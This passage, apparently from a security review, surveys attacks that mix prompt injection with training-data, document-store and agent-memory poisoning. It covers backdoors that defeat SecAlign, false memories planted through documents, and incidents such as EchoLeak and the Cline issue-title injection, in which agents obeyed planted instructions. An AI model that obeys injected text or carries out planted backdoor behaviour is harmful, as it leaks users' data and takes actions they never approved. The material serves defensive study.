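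Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Many search systems turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. A passage that closely resembles the question will rank highly but may contain nothing that changes the model's answer, while a false statement that would change the answer may never be retrieved. In the office assistant's store, a page with a false bank account is harmless as long as the search returns the genuine supplier record instead.

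Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five passages for each target question in collections of millions of texts, and the systems that searched those collections gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection was little protection, because a planted passage competes only with the few genuine ones that are relevant to the question. The systems usually passed five passages to the model, so the planted ones could fill all five places and leave nothing to contradict them. The attack is harder when the collection holds several good passages on the subject, or when the system passes more passages to the model.

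The attack assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance, so the 90% success rate applies only to chosen questions. Most other questions to the same system would be unaffected. This hardly limits the attack on some targets. An attacker can easily guess that an accounts department will ask for a supplier's bank details, and rewording the question reduced the success rate only modestly. It would be much harder to anticipate what a lawyer will ask about an unusual contract.

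A poisoned passage takes effect as soon as the system indexes it and stops working when somebody deletes it. It is therefore much easier to clean up than a poisoned model, provided that somebody notices the wrong answer and traces it to the passage. Poisoned notes in an agent's memory can cause similar problems, and a planted passage can contain instructions as well as false facts.

### Filtering the data

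If an attack needs a fixed number of documents to reach the training data, even an imperfect filter forces the attacker to supply more of them. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99%, an attacker must supply 25,000. False alarms matter less here than in the office assistant's inbox, since a developer with billions of pages can discard many good ones. The main difficulty is detecting poisoned documents in the first place.

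Most existing filters screen for poor writing, spam and text in the wrong language. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of ordinary ones, so the filters removed planted comments only slightly more often. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers, reports that one widely used pipeline let through 93.6% of the code from such a tool, although 66.5% of the audited samples had defects. Some output from these tools has already reached a released training set, at a low rate.

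Safety filters do better when the poisoned examples are openly harmful. Kong and colleagues applied the DuoGuard filter to the data for the five older attacks on Llama 3 8B, and the share of harmful requests the model answered when the trigger was present fell from 64–75% to 1–17%. They then designed poisoned examples that contained nothing harmful, which left a filter that judges each example by its content no basis for removing them. With DuoGuard in place, the model answered 86.67% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and about 4% when it was absent.

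*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes another defence, in which a language model rewrites the training text and so breaks up strange strings and fixed patterns. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed crude poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. This is expected of a faithful rewriter, because a false claim is part of the meaning it is meant to preserve.

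Developers could use provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, to defend against poisoning without having to recognise the poisoned data. They could treat visitors' comments separately from the rest of a page, give less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account, or check what has changed between two copies of the same page. Graf and colleagues suggest all of these measures but tested none. Developers would also lose useful text by adopting these measures, since much of the web's practical knowledge is in forums and comments.

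A firm can better protect its own document store, because it can record who uploaded each page and restrict who may change the important ones. If the office assistant took bank details only from records that the finance department controls, a page uploaded by somebody else could not change the details it gave, however well the page matched the question. The remaining risk is that a dishonest or deceived finance employee alters those records.

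### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A firm that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can only examine the model itself. Hughes and colleagues tested how well this works for a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger.

Three methods that used the model's weights to search for effective prompts never found the planted trigger, but they did find general jailbreaks that had the same effect on the model. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. A real defender couldn't be sure that the list included it, and couldn't try every possible phrase because the number of phrases grows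 too quickly with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion sequences of two tokens.

False candidates were also common. On one Llama model with a refusal backdoor, a typical random token led the model to answer 53% of harmful requests. Further measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its refusals removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all of the real triggers. A defender may also not need the exact trigger. One backdoor tied to a politician's name also responded to other politicians' names, with success rates of up to 97%.

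Other scanners rely on the model's memory of its training data. One by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) samples text freely from the model and looks for fragments of poisoned examples in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model with a known backdoor, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The sample was small and the texts were short, so a longer search might do better.

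A backdoor is much easier to detect for someone who already knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), patterns in the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The backdoor only switched the language of the response. The patterns that revealed the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response, so finding them is not enough to remove a backdoor.

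Removing parts of a model has had mixed success against backdoors. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain layers, the average success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 7%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. When they removed 90%, the success rate of backdoors that made a model's tone negative rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

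For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must produce the harmful command, and a sandbox or a list of permitted commands can block it. This protects against a backdoor that downloads a program, but it would not stop one that makes a coding assistant write subtle flaws into software, a case their experiments did not cover.

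## Experiments that combine injected instructions with poisoned data

Injected instructions and poisoned data can make up for each other's weaknesses. An injection may fail because the model has learned to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but poisoned training data can reverse that learning. A passage planted in a document store usually works only for questions the attacker has anticipated, but an injection can change the question. An injection's effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the agent saves the injection to memory.

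Researchers have tested four combinations:

- Poisoned training data makes a model more obedient to injected instructions in general.
- A backdoor makes a model obey injected instructions that carry the attacker's trigger, while it goes on ignoring others.
- An injection steers a system's search towards passages that the attacker has planted in the document store.
- An injection gets an agent to save a false note, which takes effect in a later session.

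An attacker who targets training data must act before the developer finishes the model. Attacks on a document store or an agent's memory need no access to training, so many more people could attempt them.

### Making a model more obedient to injections

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, attacked the stage at which developers train a model on good answers and human preferences. Their method, PoisonedAlign, adds training examples that reward the model for switching to an instruction planted in its input data. The method uses no trigger, so anyone who later injects instructions can exploit the weakness.

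The researchers took 1,000 examples from each of two public datasets and added 100 poisoned ones, or 10%. They used preference training on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o mini. They then tried 49 pairings of a user's task with an injected one, using simple language tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction.

The effect was largest on Llama 3 8B. Its average score for following injections, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.33 with one dataset (from 0.37 with clean training to 0.70 with poisoned training) and by 0.27 with the other. Gemma 7B was about as vulnerable. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.12 for Llama 2 and Falcon, and by 0.17 to 0.20 for GPT-4o mini.

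These scores count an injection as successful only if the model does the attacker's task and drops the user's. On a looser measure, which ignores whether the model also does the user's task, Llama 3's score rose only from 0.56 to 0.71. The cleanly trained model often did both tasks, while the poisoned one nearly always dropped the user's. Dropping the user's task makes the attack easier to notice, so an attacker who wants the office assistant to leak a contract quietly would prefer that it also write the employee's reply.

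Ordinary benchmark scores hardly changed. Llama 3 went from 63.4% to 63.6% on a general knowledge test and from 76.6% to 75.3% on school mathematics. A firm that checked only such scores would miss the weakness. But the weakness needs no trigger, so running the same injection test on the model before and after training should reveal it clearly.

Two backdoor detectors did poorly. BAIT, which scans a model for a fixed hidden response, gave the clean and poisoned versions of Llama 3 nearly identical scores, both high enough to raise an alarm. BEAT, which examines individual inputs, caught at least 98% of injections in the style used for the poisoning on the preference-trained model at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 12% to 16% of the plainest ones. It also caught 68% to 81% of injections in the poisoning style on an unpoisoned Llama 3, so it was partly detecting injections rather than poisoning.

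Shao and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples but not the size of the clean dataset, so it is unclear whether 100 examples would be enough in a much larger one. Souly and colleagues' results on backdoors suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. Shao and colleagues also did not test whether later training against injection, such as SecAlign, would repair the model.

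### Backdoors that defeat the instruction hierarchy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested such a repair on models with a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, so that the models would obey an instruction in the data if it carried the trigger. They then trained the models, as a defender would, on about 20,000 further examples with StruQ or SecAlign, which teach a model to follow the developer's prompt rather than instructions in the data.

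In the phishing task, the injected text tells the model to show the user a link to a fraudulent site. The table gives attack success rates over 500 tests for the most successful of five ordinary injection methods in each case.

| Model | Ordinary injection, StruQ | With trigger, StruQ | Ordinary injection, SecAlign | With trigger, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
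| Mistral 7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0% | 98.2% |

A firm that tested these models with ordinary injections would conclude that SecAlign had practically solved the problem. It would not detect the backdoor from general knowledge scores either, since the backdoor lowered them by no more than half a percentage point.

The backdoor worked less reliably in other tasks. When the injected text asked for an advertisement, SecAlign reduced the success rate to 50% on Mistral, but the rate stayed at 100% on the other two models. When the attacker wanted a password from the system prompt, injections with the trigger succeeded 59% to 63% of the time after SecAlign training. On Mistral, ordinary injections already succeeded in more than half of those tests, so the backdoor added little.

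On Qwen2, 500 poisoned examples worked about as well as 2,000. With 100, the success rate fell to around 70% without a defence and to around 7% after StruQ training.

Filters for improbable text would have missed the poisoned examples, because the models assigned them higher probability on average than clean ones. Chen and colleagues also tried fine-mixing, which replaces some of a model's weights with those of the clean original and then retrains it on clean data. On Llama 3, this eliminated the phishing attack, but the advertisement attack still succeeded half the time. On the other two models, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

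The backdoor did not necessarily disable the models' other guardrails. In one example, an injection with the trigger made Qwen2 produce harmful content, while Llama 3 refused. One example per model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the distinction between rules about whose instructions a model should follow and rules about what it may produce.

### Why later training may not have removed the backdoor

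Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated several backdoors with later training, whereas SecAlign barely weakened this backdoor on the phishing task. No experiment has compared the two cases directly, so any explanation for the different results is an inference from studies that differ in many ways.

The most likely reason is that SecAlign's examples do not conflict with the backdoor. They teach the model to ignore injected instructions that lack the trigger. The model can get every example right and still obey instructions with the trigger, because the training never penalises this. Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training, by contrast, penalised the planted behaviour.

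This can't be the whole explanation, because the 100,000 clean examples that almost eliminated their refusal backdoor did not target it either. The amount of training probably matters too, since Chen and colleagues used only about a fifth as many examples for their repair. StruQ's success against the version with 100 poisoned examples suggests that the strength of the backdoor also matters.

SecAlign's training objective may also contribute, because it includes a term that discourages large changes from the starting model, which here was the backdoored one. But StruQ, which has no such term, did no better against the full backdoor.

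An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same backdoored model different kinds and amounts of later training. One version of the training could include injected instructions surrounded by many kinds of unusual text. If the lack of conflict is the main reason, that training should weaken the backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

### Steering a search towards planted passages

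PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the user's question in advance. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by adding an injection. The attacker first plants a few passages that support a false answer to a question they choose. Later, they append text to whatever the user asks. This text steers the search towards the planted passages and tells the model to answer the attacker's question.

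The attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on average with five planted passages, across eight models and three collections of questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded 92% of the time in the same tests. Injection alone, with normal search and no planted passages, succeeded about 46% of the time.

The figure for injection alone is not comparable with the other two because it comes from three small models and a looser test, which counted an answer as a success if it contained an important word from the attacker's question. Results ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the model and the collection. Wang and colleagues say that without planted passages, a test requiring the exact false answer often gives a success rate near zero. The combination's advantage over injection alone is therefore probably larger than the figures suggest.

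The combined attack's lead over PoisonedRAG is less certain. The combined attack used one target question for each of three collections, so its average depends on how easy those questions were, while PoisonedRAG had to supply a false answer for each user's question. The average also leaves out models on which the combined attack did worse than PoisonedRAG. Some safety-trained models refused under every attack.

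The main limitation is that the attacker must be able to change both the user's question and the document store. A compromised browser extension, or a program that passes messages between the user and the assistant, could let the attacker change the question. But an attacker in that position might also be able to alter the answer on its way back, and would then not need to plant passages in the store. Few attackers are likely to control the question and the store but not the answer.

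Users may also notice the attack. An employee who asks about a late invoice and gets an answer to a different question has reason to be suspicious. The danger is greater if another program acts on the answer without a person reading it, or if one false answer would fit many questions.

The experiments used a prompt with no guardrails, so they don't show how well the attack would work against a defended system. On the hardest collection, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time with one planted passage and more than 90% of the time with five. Retrieving ten passages instead of five reduced the success rate on one Qwen model from 97% to 82%, because the extra genuine passages diluted the false ones. A defender can also look for unexpected text at the end of questions and check who added each retrieved passage.

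### Writing false notes through ordinary questions

In an attack on agent memory, the injection itself creates the poisoned data. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can do this without access to the memory itself. Their attack, MINJA, applies to agents that save past tasks as examples and share them among all users. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to record a false connection, for instance that one patient's data are filed under another patient's number. When someone later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the false records and copies their reasoning.

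The tests covered a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a false record, and 76.8% of later questions about the chosen subject led to the attacker's result. The second rate ranged from 57% for swapping patients to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

These memories contained few genuine records. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless questions from other users from 25 to 100, the success rate of the patient-swapping attack fell from 69% to 31%, although the shopping attack and one that swapped medicines stayed above 80%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) retested the approach on two smaller models, with six correct records about the victim already in memory. The attack succeeded at most 38% of the time on GPT-4o mini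 and 27% on Llama 3.1 8B, and much less often when the agent retrieved fewer records. In the test that reached 38%, every attempt to plant a record had worked, so the correct records seem to have protected the agent when it used its memory.

GPT-4o was unreliable at detecting the attacks. When asked to flag any risky question, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions about patients, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. For the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 attack questions. Giving each user a separate memory is a simpler remedy, though an attacker who hijacks the victim's account could still bypass it.

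Other attacks need different access. The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) plants its record in a single interaction, whereas the older AgentPoison has to edit the memory directly. The InjecMEM attack also targets a whole topic rather than a named item. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines poisoning through tool results and criticizes some earlier studies of this route for testing only agents their own researchers had built.

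### False notes from documents and tool results

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attack that would work against a private memory, because the attacker only has to get the user's assistant to read a document. Hidden text in the document leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address. The researchers measured each stage separately and ran the later conversations in a simulated agent environment. The table shows their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the user's later request was on a related subject.

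| Model | False memory saved | Retrieved later | Influenced the agent once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

If the stages were independent, an attack's overall chance of success would be

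P(saved) × P(retrieved) × P(used, once retrieved)

Multiplying the separate rates gives about 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) and about 79% for GPT-5.4. Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3.0% to 66.0% across the models, so multiplication overstates the combined rate for at least one of them. The memories that were easiest to plant may not have been the ones that agents acted on most readily.

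Sonnet's protection came almost entirely from refusing to save the memory. It was much less strict about false preferences and beliefs, saving 64.2% of them. The software around the model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 saved false memories less often when it ran in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the search retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time, so a false memory can go unused for a long time.

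Stricter instructions in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. One optimised set reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. The same instructions kept the rate at zero for Sonnet and Gemini, even against the adapted attack. Of 25 attacks that had already worked in the tests, 24 also saved the false memory on the public ChatGPT website, and 24 did so on Claude's. This confirms that the risk exists outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often an untested attack would work.

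### How long one poisoned result lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single poisoned tool result through long series of tasks. The study joins tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences, in which each task is a separate session and only the memory and the simulated workplace carry over. The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more. The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, combined with five memory systems.

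In the first two columns of figures, each sequence consisted of similar tasks and began with an empty memory, and a program had optimised the attack text for each memory system. In the last two columns, each sequence mixed four kinds of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory.

| Memory system | Attack worked in first session | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, full memory | Sequences affected at least once, full memory |
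|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

With all five systems, the optimised attack did more harm per task in later sessions than in the session where the agent first read it. A test that ends with the first session, as most injection benchmarks do, would therefore underestimate its harm. Simple attack text did more harm per task in the first session, so the greater harm in later sessions depends on an attacker who prepares for the memory system.

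A full memory greatly weakened the attack, as the correct patient records had done in the retest of MINJA. Part of the drop comes from mixing different kinds of work, but harmless history by itself reduced the share of later sessions in which Letta retrieved the poison from 56% to 8%. The sequences averaged about 22 tasks, so even an attack that affected one task in 19 with Memora reached almost half of the sequences.

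The design of the memory explains some of the differences. Graphiti usually stored the poisoned text but searched only the short facts it had extracted, and these often left out the instruction. Memora could follow links back to the original text, so it retrieved the poison far more often. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly reports that agents that save and retrieve more readily do better on long tasks but are easier to exploit. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks.

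An agent that acted on the poison sometimes saved a record of what it had done, which created another poisoned note. With A-MEM, Letta and Memora, more than half of the sessions that retrieved optimised poison retrieved at least one of these later notes, usually alongside the original. Deleting only the original note would not have cleaned up these memories.

### Access, models and actions compared

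| Study | Access the attacker needs | Models | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Alignment data, then text the model reads | Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini | Text only |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, then text the model reads | Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Text only |
| Wang and colleagues | The user's question and the document store | Eight open models, from 7 billion to more than 100 billion parameters | Text only |
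| Dong and colleagues | An account on an agent with shared memory | Mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Reasoning and choices in test environments |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user's assistant reads | Six large models from early 2026 | Saved memories, replies and simulated tool actions |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | GPT-5.6 Luna and three others | Simulated tool actions over many sessions |

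The highest success rates come from attacks that need the most access. The experiments that poisoned training data also used small models and measured only the text those models produced. A model that prints a phishing link might not send an email or make a payment just as readily, and larger models with more safety training might be more or less resistant. The memory studies are closer to real use, because the attacker needs little access and the agents have tools, but their success rates vary much more.

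None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on poisoned data would carry out an injected instruction through a tool. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' study of backdoored agents, in which a trigger planted in something the agent read usually failed to produce the malicious command. Unlike Chen and colleagues' backdoor, this attack had to survive a developer's whole training process.

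### From planted data to a harmful action

Suppose a supplier's email leads the office assistant to save a note saying that copies of all invoices should go to an outside address. Weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice. The search retrieves the note, and the model mistakes it for the employee's preference and adds the address. The mail server checks only that the employee may send email, so it sends a copy to the outside address. The assistant then saves a record of the task, which makes copying that address look like established practice.

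Poisoned training data can also cause a model to propose a tool call that serves an attacker. The poisoned examples enter a dataset, their effect survives later training, and an email with the right trigger eventually activates it. The software that runs the tools cannot distinguish the resulting tool call from one caused by an injected instruction.

| Step the attack must complete | Where a defender can break it |
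|---|---|
| Harmful material enters the training data, document store or memory | Restrict who can add material, and don't let text from outsiders create lasting notes without approval |
| It survives until somebody uses the system | Train on clean data, let old notes expire, and keep a record of where each note came from |
| It reaches the model's prompt | Give each user a separate memory, and scan questions and retrieved passages |
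| The model acts on it | Train the model to rank instructions by source |
| The tool call goes through | Have ordinary code check the recipient, the data and the action |
| The effect continues | Trace and delete every note that descends from the original |

An attack has to complete nearly all of these steps, so several modest safeguards can multiply into a strong one, but only if one attack can't weaken several of them or secretly disable the one that matters most. In the backdoor experiment, SecAlign looked almost perfect against ordinary injections on the phishing task, but the attack's success rate was at least 240 times higher with the trigger because the attacker had already tampered with the safeguard.

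A check in ordinary code does not depend on what the model has learned. If the office assistant may send invoices only to addresses in the firm's records, the rule works the same way whether an outside address came from a false note, a backdoor or a plain injection. None of the combined experiments tested such a rule, so the argument for it relies on how it works and on tests of defences against injection alone. The rule would not catch a false bank account in a payment the employee had requested.

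Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which track where data came from, would need to extend that tracking to memory. If the assistant saves a short note summarizing a supplier's email without a label, the next session has no record that the content came from an outsider. The label would have to stay with the note through every summary and merge, and a note based on several sources would need the label of the least trusted one.

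## Flaws and incidents reported in deployed systems

Reports about real products differ in how strong their evidence of a problem is. In a demonstration, researchers make a product misbehave on their own accounts or on a copy of the system, and the vendor may not agree that anything is wrong. A patched vulnerability is a flaw that the vendor has acknowledged and fixed, and it usually has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. In an attack with victims, someone uses the technique on people who did not agree to a test. Most famous cases are patched vulnerabilities with no known victims.

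### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Microsoft patched in 2025, closely resembles the earlier example of the supplier's email. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot pass on private data by sending an employee one email. The attack did not require any specific action by the employee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Copilot uses RAG, so the email presumably stayed in the mailbox until a question led Copilot to retrieve it, like a poisoned page in a document store.

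This is a confused deputy problem, because Copilot acted with the employee's right to read the firm's material. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the email got past both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and the removal of links from Copilot's answers. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison says he had already seen a dozen products with this kind of flaw, where the model puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.

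The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. Microsoft fixed it without any action from customers.

About a year later, researchers found SearchLeak, a flaw in the business version of Copilot. Microsoft rated it critical and patched it too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one click on a link could expose emails, security codes and files. The injected prompt came in the link, so a better filter for incoming email would not have stopped the attack.

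### Notes that survive in memory

Other flaws let an attacker write to the assistant's memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which injected instructions could save false notes to Copilot's long-term memory. If the attacker also had a way to send data out, a note saved by a single injection could leak material from the user's later conversations. Some planted instructions also waited for the user's next action before calling a tool. The laboratory studies measured the same sequence, but here it affected a product that firms were using and could end in data theft.

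Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes three flaws, now patched, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. One let a web page write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary of it. The other two let a link run a prompt as soon as the page loaded and let that prompt send data from connected accounts, such as Gmail, to an outside server. The memory attack misused Copilot's permission to save notes, and the guardrail that failed was the separation between the user's request and the text of the page.

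Planted notes survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device, according to United Nations University. Changing the password doesn't help because the attacker no longer needs access to the account and the assistant itself brings the note back. The user has to review the memory or reset it. Microsoft's patch stops attackers from planting new notes this way but doesn't necessarily remove those already saved. Breached.company (2026) reports that there is no evidence of exploitation and that the flaws did not affect business versions of Copilot.

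MemoryTrap, a patched vulnerability that Cisco found in Claude Code, could be exploited by running ordinary code instead of injecting text. Claude Code stored its memory in text files on the user's computer and loaded their first 200 lines into the system prompt. In Cisco's test, a user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved its offer to install the required packages. An installation script then rewrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed a setting to add extra text to each later prompt. The changes persisted through new sessions and restarts, even if the user had switched automatic memory off.

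Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude obeyed every time. The researchers then planted false security advice. When they asked where to store an API key, which works like a password for a program, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning. A developer who followed that advice could expose the key long after deleting the malicious project. Human approval was the first guardrail to fail, because users who agree to an installation learn very little about what the installed scripts will do.

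Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives a planted note less authority. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. Anthropic has a point that a script with those rights could have stolen the keys directly, but a planted note could do a different kind of harm by changing an agent's advice for months. Cisco researcher Idan Habler told Help Net Security that a single poisoned memory could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). The fix also doesn't appear to prevent a script from writing the note, so some of the protection still depends on how well the model ranks its instructions.

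### Companies that plant notes in other people's assistants

The clearest evidence of people using injected instructions to poison memory outside the laboratory comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic.

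The attack again misuses the assistant's ability to save memories. The instruction hierarchy offers little protection because the text arrives as the user's own message, as a pasted email does.

These attempts targeted real people, and every company involved was a legitimate business. It is less clear whether they worked, and nobody has confirmed a victim. Microsoft says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and it does not identify anyone who received a biased recommendation. Its examples of harm, such as a small business ruined by bad investment advice, are hypothetical.

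Microsoft responded with prompt filters, and Copilot users can view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. But free tools generate these links, so a marketing department can try the technique without knowing anything about attacks. Some of the prompts promoted sites that give health or financial advice, where a lasting bias could do more harm than it would in recipe recommendations.

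In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that another legitimate company, Alibaba Cloud, had used injection in practice rather than in a demonstration. It had sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop, but a user whose agent complied would have lost private data regardless of the purpose.

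### An injected issue title in a software supply chain

The best-documented attack with victims involved Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to read new GitHub issues, which are public bug reports from users. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the computer that processed it. The software put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that told Claude which commands to run.

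Cline let this automation read the code and write to issues on GitHub, but not change the code. However, the automation shared a cache, a store of files that programs reuse to save time, with a separate program that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could get Claude to run code that put altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly program to load them, and then steal the credentials for publishing Cline. This attack misused Claude's access to commands, and the guardrails that failed were the model's resistance to injection and the separation between the two programs.

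Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested it on a copy of the project. In *Clinejection* (2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran the injected command in every attempt. The model had a good average score on the ART benchmark but did not resist the injection in this setup.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach Cline. After getting no useful answer, he published it on February 9. Cline removed the automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript software. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working credentials. He forwarded the message to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. On February 17, somebody used the npm token that Cline had failed to delete to publish an altered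 version of its command-line program.

Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026). Some of those were probably automatic, so the number of people affected may be lower. Cline found no other change to the program and says nobody accessed user data.

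The connection between these victims and the injection is likely but not certain. Khan found failed runs of the nightly program between January 31 and February 3 that showed signs of his own public cache-poisoning tool. He could not establish how the intruder got in, though he considered the issue title the most obvious route. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. An outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published the flaw and used the test for a real injection.

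Cline calls the effect on users low based on what the attacker did with the token, while the outside investigation describes the severity as the highest possible based on what the attacker could have done. Khan points out that the credentials exposed before February 9 could also have published updates to Cline's editor extension. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many of those copies would have updated automatically.

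If the investigation is right, injected text planted data that persisted and took effect later, making this the known attack closest to combining injection with poisoning. But the poisoned data were files for an ordinary program. No model learned from them or read them as notes, so the case doesn't show that attackers have used a poisoned agent memory to cause a breach.

Cline removed the automation, stopped using the cache in programs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties every release to a specific build. It also said that any future automation of this kind would have read access but would not be able to run commands. None of these remedies involved making the model better at recognising injections.

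### Demonstrations without a complete fix

Some demonstrated attacks are hard to patch because they exploit what the product is meant to do. SecurityWeek reports that in January 2026 the security company Zenity told OpenAI about such an attack on a browsing agent, whose purpose is to read web pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. OpenAI acknowledged the report. Zenity also demonstrated an attack on Claude's Chrome extension in which the user asked for a summary of recent messages and a malicious email led to the takeover of the user's accounts.

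Invariant Labs published an earlier demonstration that used a malicious tool server to attack an agent connected to WhatsApp. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, dates the publication to April 2025.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all of the attacks exploited the same flaw. Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Another team used a single email to rewrite an agent's memory. This attack was probably MemGhost, which Forkast reports succeeded in 87.5% of 56 tests on one agent. The other attacks involved poisoned models and connectors.

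Constantin is broadly right, since agents that act for a user often cannot identify who is really behind a request. The attacks need very different remedies, though. Ordinary code can check whether the user or another extension started a task, but no code can reliably decide whether a sentence in an email is an instruction. Grouping the attacks together makes the extension problem look harder to solve than it is.

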